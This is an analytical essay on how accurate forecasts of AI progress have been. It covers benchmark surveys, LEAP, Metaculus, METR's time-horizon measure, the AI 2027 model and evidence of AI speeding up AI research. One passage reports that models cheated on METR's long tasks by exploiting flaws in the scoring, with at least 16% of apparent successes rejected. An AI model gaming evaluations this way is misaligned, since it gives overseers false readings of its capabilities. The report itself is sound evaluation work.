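Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public but did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited those rules. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, possibly enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

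Discussion between the groups did not always improve their forecasts. Both groups' final predictions were that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, a range developers had passed by 2025. A reader of the post on Planned Obsolescence found in the tournament's full report that the experts had started with a much higher figure than the superforecasters, then lowered it after the groups talked.

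### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the turn of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the typical researcher in Grace's surveys. The benchmarks covered machine learning research (RE-Bench, on which 1 is the level of a human expert's solution), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), simple office tasks on a computer (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers (FrontierMath). Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the true value.

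| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
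| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasts were good compared with those from the 2021 contest. The median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than a percentage point, partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it.

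In the respondents' written reasons for their Cybench forecasts, Epoch AI found that some hadn't extended the existing trend and had just said that the problems looked hard. Others were predicting corporate behavior as well as ability. They wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would bring scrutiny.

Respondents made their largest error on revenue, forecasting about half the actual figure even though they expected AI to advance faster than almost anyone else did. The starting figure they saw was out of date, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. In their written reasons, many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

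Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, on which many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

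### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The errors grew again in the next round, although the forecasters had more recent data. LEAP has asked its panel near-term questions since the summer of 2025, and Todd, who joined that August, scored its forecasts and his own in October 2026. He had predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panelists expected. Models reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

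Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The size of this jump is uncertain. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Todd had predicted a best score of 23% for the end of 2026, but he gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

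In another LEAP question, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would achieve by the end of 2026. This measure, from the AI testing organization METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had occurred in 18 days. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours looked about right.

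Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

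Members of the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But Todd's conclusion that superforecasters, along with the public, underestimated progress most doesn't hold on every question. Superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts on time horizons, with a median date of 2028 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, compared with the experts' 2030.

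### Mathematics

In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, Todd reports. No other scored forecast missed by more years. The survey gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example. These are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize, of which mathematicians had solved one since the list appeared in 2000.

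On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents running in parallel, according to the Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). On October 6 the company followed with solutions to at least 372 other long-standing problems, and in November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*. The researchers had expected a wait of 29 years, but it lasted less than two.

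Other forecasters were closer but still underestimated the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. They answered in August and September 2025, a year before it happened. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

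Metaculus had two questions on the subject. In one, which opened in 2024, 17 forecasters estimated when an AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem without human help. Their median was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The terms require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the official date will be some time after the proof. The other question, which the user isinlor (2020) posted, was whether the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by AI. In late 2025 the forecasters gave that a 38% chance, which now looks much better than the forecast of the date. The question set no early deadline, so they could give AI a serious chance of beating human mathematicians without having to predict when either would succeed.

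Both questions illustrate that a site's general reputation is a poor guide to the reliability of any one of its forecasts. A median from 17 people is much weaker evidence than one from the more than 1,300 who answered Metaculus's question about human parity, but readers who see only the predicted date cannot tell how many people contributed to it.

Todd attributes his error to two things: he did not expect models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That doubt was reasonable in 2025, because every FrontierMath problem has an answer that someone had already worked out. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics, where a model can check much of its own reasoning.

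Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people were making predictions about AI that someone was likely to be right about mathematics, with or without a reliable method.

The October results also give a rough idea of how far the ability extends. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents 4,000 problems, so they solved at least 9%. The company did not say which problems they failed to solve. Without that list, forecasters can't work out what makes a problem hard for the model, or how soon it might solve more.

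### Predictions that came too early

Almost all the errors so far were in the same direction, but AI company leaders have often predicted too much. The small website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), follows 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. The one success was a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. These are the failures:

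- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one success in five doesn't measure how accurate these people are overall. Some of the failures depend on interpretation, because "smarter than any human" is about as hard to grade as AGI. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Amodei's prediction about code roughly fits this rule, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Hinton's doesn't, because hospitals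 still employ radiologists five years after his deadline.

Hinton's prediction was about a job, and jobs and the wider economy have changed much less than AI's test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very quickly, which he thinks has clearly come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world. He finds the absence of extra growth and job losses more puzzling because AI did improve so quickly.

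There are several possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. One is that people need time to put a new ability to use. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. If he is right, the economic effects are delayed but will come. Another explanation is that benchmarks exaggerate ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that test designers favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He points to figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handled much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implied. In that case, a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still greatly overestimate what AI can do in an office.

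The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, has said that models become more impressive at the rate expected by people who think AGI is near, and more useful at the rate expected by people who think it is far away. Revenue, which measures what customers will pay, is an exception because it grew faster than either group expected. Adoption also exceeded forecasts. Most LEAP forecasters expected workers to be using AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Businesses are evidently buying and using AI faster than forecasters expected, but they are not yet producing much more.

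### Bias and overconfidence

A forecast can fail because its central estimate is too low or because its range is too narrow. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40%, with an 80% interval from 35% to 45%, and the result is 60%. If results keep landing above her estimates, the estimates are biased and she should raise them. If they keep landing outside her intervals on both sides, her estimates may be fine on average, but she is overconfident and should widen the intervals.

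In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini described a way to detect overconfidence before the results are known. He asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for many of them he requested a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Respondents could have answered "0 to 100", but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no value lies inside more than half of them, so at least half will be wrong whatever happens. Carlini saw the same pattern on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models were useless.

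Respondents to the 2025 survey did much better. Of their 906 usable 80% intervals, about 77% contained the true value. Those who gave intervals may have been a more careful group, since intervals were optional and fewer than half of respondents gave them. Results also varied widely by question. The intervals for RE-Bench and SWE-bench were slightly too wide, while only 58% of those for revenue contained the true value. All the intervals were for just seven outcomes, so one or two surprises could have changed the overall figure considerably.

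Bias was the greater problem in most of the other exercises. Todd reports that three of his five scored forecasts fell within his intervals and that the other two missed because he had expected much slower progress. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were biased and also gave too narrow a range. They expected 13% on MATH and practically ruled out 20%. A wider range would not have improved the central estimate, but it would have shown anyone relying on the forecast that 50% was possible.

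Forecasters have found it hard to correct for past bias. By late 2025 they knew that earlier forecasts had underestimated AI on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, yet LEAP's experts still predicted 14% for a score that soon reached 33%. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as respondents who had seen o3's score did when they overestimated progress on FrontierMath. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he was trusting the faster trend and allowing for S-curves, and that his forecasts then became more accurate, but he has had less than a year to test this approach.

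### From one-year forecasts to a date for AGI

The results so far don't justify relying on the most accurate short-term forecasters to date the arrival of AGI. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. In the XPT, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on dangers over the rest of the century, including the danger from AI.

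Forecasters can largely agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree mainly about what a high benchmark score means for progress towards AGI, and much less about what the scores will be. Two such people could give the same correct answers to every short-term question, year after year, while their AGI dates stayed decades apart.

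The direction of the errors might be more useful. Forecasters have mostly expected AI's abilities to arrive later than they did, which is a reason to suspect that their AGI dates are too late as well. In August 2025 Todd expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years later. They came within three points of that after 13 months, roughly a fifth of the time. Shortening the wait for AGI in the same proportion would move LEAP's median from 2050 to about 2031. But forecasters were most wrong about mathematics, and the date of AGI depends on the abilities AI acquires last. The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI would handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but it took longer. For abilities like that, the correction would make the forecast later.

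Todd's rule for company leaders is just as hard to extend to AGI. Under the rule, what they expect in six months takes six to eighteen months. Todd derived it from predictions about products and test scores over months, and nobody has checked it on predictions made years ahead or on anything as broad as AGI. Applied to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, it would give a range from 2028 to 2035.

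Some evidence suggests that forecasters are less reliable about AGI itself. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the XPT ended, about 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. The extra two years can hardly explain the difference. Their median estimate in that survey was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. During the tournament, superforecasters who answered a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed had given medians of about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which suggests a figure well above 13% for 2070. The two definitions of AGI were not identical, and ChatGPT came out during the later survey, though its release should have raised the survey estimate.

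On the Bostrom question, which also has a 2030 deadline, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts gave 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

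## Forecasts from task length and automated AI research, 2025 and 2026

A benchmark score is hard to convert into a date for AGI, because nobody knows what score an AGI would get. In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, which measures the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. High values on this scale are easier to picture, because most people have some idea of what a worker gets done in a day, a month or a year. *AI 2027* based part of its model on METR's figures, and later versions of the model added other evidence of how much AI was contributing to AI research.

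### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it makes a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

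METR measured the length of a task by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them. It took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task counted as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

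Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. This is the S-curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmarks, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. In METR's results, a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon has these chances:

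| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can differ widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

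Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that happened to be easy for AI would raise every model's horizon together.

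The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that models can complete a task 80% of the time about 14 months after they can complete it half the time. The title refers to a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Under that model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on 19-minute tasks and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. For work where mistakes are expensive, the 50% horizon greatly overstates what an employer can hand over to an agent.

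### From one hour to one month

The best model METR had tested in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. A working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at seven months each and 30 months at four. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the arithmetic gives these dates:

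| Horizon | Doublings | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a day) | 3.0 | December 2026 | March 2026 |
| 40 hours (a week) | 5.3 | April 2028 | December 2026 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 7.4 | July 2029 | September 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 11.0 | August 2031 | November 2028 |

Kwa and colleagues also forecast that AI would be able to do month-long tasks by mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They chose a month partly because new employees become useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does. Their interval accounts for measurement noise, but not for the chance that the trend will change or that real work differs from METR's tasks, which they considered larger uncertainties.

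METR (2026) revised its estimate of the trend in January 2026, after replacing its tasks with a larger set of 228 and measuring 14 models again. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old ones. Counting only models released since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days, compared with 109. Most of the difference came from the change in tasks. The measured horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but the revision shows that a reasonable change in what the test includes can noticeably change the estimated growth rate.

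Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, already past the eight-hour mark. Starting from one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months would have given three hours by then, and doubling every four months would have given about seven.

### Running out of long tasks

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails in order to find where its success rate crosses 50%, but Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even the low end of the interval is above the three hours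 that the seven-month trend predicted, so the evidence that progress had sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much it had sped up.

When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not settle on a single number, because the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task (METR, 2026). According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

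Cheating affects other models too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes they checked on tasks longer than eight hours. It also notes that in October METR's chart still had no time horizon for any newer leading model. Anyone who extended the trend line at the end of 2026 therefore started from a point that was months old and above the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

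Better long tasks would fix much of this, but would not show how METR's tasks compare with ordinary work. Like other benchmark tasks, METR's are tidier than real work and require no prior context. When METR asked contractors to make some fixes to its own software, they took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work for a newcomer than for an experienced employee, who might do the same work in an hour or two.

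Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks for messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. If that holds for real jobs, messiness delays when AI can do them but doesn't prevent it. But even the messiest tasks were much tidier than most office work, where AI could still be improving more slowly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's data, finds that the time a software task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes.

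### The curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared a few weeks after METR's paper. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, its lead author, Kokotajlo, had written a year-by-year account of AI's future. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the new scenario, considers the earlier account remarkably accurate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but he lists some errors. For example, Kokotajlo expected an AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and one did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened.

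In the new scenario, coding agents become good enough in early 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and is far beyond it by early 2028. The 2027 date came partly from a model with two variants. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon until AI could do the coding work of a leading AI company. The other estimated when AI would master a set of machine learning research tasks, then added time for each thing those tasks left out, such as working in a very large codebase. The variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, who led this part of the work, gave 2030 as his own estimate because he thought the model might be missing something.

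The variant based on METR's data gave a large share of its weight to a curve that grows faster than an exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next two take 4.5 and 4.05 months, and the infinite series adds up to 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it would take to reach 167 hours from different starting points.

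| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at its faster-than-exponential curve. With this curve, assuming that AI could handle only one-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks, which are 3,600 times longer, would delay the forecast date by only 16 months. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the curve's assumed shape and very little on what AI could do. Titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's past results poorly. METR's own comparison supports this, since an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

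Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the idea that growth would speed up. An AGI could do any task that a person could, however long, so its horizon would have no limit. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve has to bend upwards before AGI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a more practical reason that many people find convincing. Once a model can plan and correct errors well enough to do a task of several weeks, it probably has most of the skills it needs for one of several months.

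That argument is good evidence that the curve will bend, but not of when. Doubling times might start to shrink at a horizon of an hour or of a year, and METR's data from before 2025 were not enough to tell which. The faster doublings since 2024 don't resolve this either. Epoch AI found that a one-time increase in the growth rate predicts later results about as well as continuing acceleration does.

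### How the authors' dates moved

Lifland's corrections coincided with evidence that AI might not help programmers. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did real tasks on software they knew well and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Lifland cited this slowdown and the corrections as his reasons for moving his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

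The AI Futures Project has published a record of both men's medians. In recent years these have referred to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
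| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Before 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo had both moved their forecasts much earlier. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in mid-2022, when the results on MATH and MMLU surprised him. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 (inferred by the project from a probability he gave on Metaculus) to 2027 by the end of 2022. It stayed at 2027 for the next two years, so his expected wait shrank from about five years to two or three.

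In January 2026, newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat, and several exaggerated its size. The Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the most likely year in the 2025 scenario with the output of a new model run with median settings, and readers would naturally have taken the difference as a change of mind. The output on the project's website also used Lifland's settings, although the articles treated it as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Those are still large changes for nine months, and most forecasters would have done better to state wider ranges than to keep moving their medians.

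The new model was the AI Futures Model, which the project released in December 2025. It aims first at a milestone called the automated coder. An AI qualifies when the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then follows a loop:

1. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the authors call research taste.
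2. Better coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more useful.
3. The company therefore finds better methods faster, which adds to its effective compute.

The model's first version used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The forecasters still had to choose the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers, and doubted that any finite horizon was right. They also disagreed about how sharply the curve would bend, which heavily affected the predicted dates.

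### Speed-up and revenue as inputs

In mid-2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead added two other ways to set that requirement. They gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubled every five months, and that the requirement for an automated coder was an uplift of about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from July 2026, that puts the automated coder in April 2028.

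This method has a clearer finishing line than the time horizon does, but a much less certain start. Evidence for the current uplift ranged from 1.04, the low end of a later METR study of developers, to 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the choice of starting value moves the date by about two and a half years:

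| Uplift in July 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | early 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | summer 2027 |

The doubling time is no more certain. Anthropic's staff had reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies the excess over 1 was doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo used five months because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the excess by the same proportion, their answers can still give the right doubling time, but not if they exaggerate more over time.

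The revenue method fits the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the capability of its models. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed the revenue at which a company would have an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Nobody has a theory of how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

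Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date. He had chosen each method's inputs by judgment without calculating the results first, and took the agreement as some reason for confidence. But his general sense of how fast AI is moving may have influenced all the inputs, so the methods are less independent than three separate measurements would be.

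The forecasters also compared *AI 2027*'s figures for revenue, benchmark scores, research speed and other measures with what had happened. They found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. Research speed-up was well behind, partly because they now thought AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they had believed when writing it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

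Some events in the scenario had not occurred at all. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was to have American public concern about AI rising much faster than surveys showed. The forecasters scored themselves, though they published their misses along with their hits. The score also covers only the slower part of the scenario. The claim that made it famous, that AI research would accelerate sharply once AI could do most of it, will not be tested until 2027.

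Both forecasters' medians moved to earlier dates during 2026, though the mid-year revision changed them only slightly. A larger change followed in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again after METR published a study of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%. He says he disagrees with the project on this, which implies that the project now puts the chance at 50% or higher.

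### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In the AI Futures Model, the loop shortens the wait for AGI only if AI speeds up research as a whole. Faster coding alone has a limited effect. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.9 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Each discovery may also be harder to find than the last. Suppose an improvement in AI doubles the research effort available to a company. Progress accelerates if the next equal improvement needs less than twice the effort, because it then comes sooner than the last one did, but the acceleration fades if it needs more than twice the effort.

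Outside estimates of the speed-up were modest in early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* put it at about 1.4 times for research engineering at the start of the year, rising to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic by spring. Staff at Anthropic reported a much larger speed-up, but METR's study of developers had shown that such impressions can be badly wrong. In May METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

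Output is harder to misjudge than feelings of productivity, but it also needs interpretation. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a note by the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, calculates that this implies research at least twice as fast under any standard economic model. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of the code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion, as did Anthropic, at least at the time. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), the company described research as significantly faster because of AI but probably not yet twice as fast, and said it was less confident of this than before because its tests had become too easy.

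Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at deciding which goals were worth pursuing. The AI Futures Model treats this skill, called research taste, separately from coding. A shortage of it could hold back the loop of AI improving AI even after AI writes all the code.

The most detailed study came out on November 5, 2026, after METR researchers had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which meant the company had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that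 faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and thought AI's help with research probably caused most of it. It saw no clear obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months.

METR used judgment to decide how much of the measured rise in scores to credit to AI. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything sensitive, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team and quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

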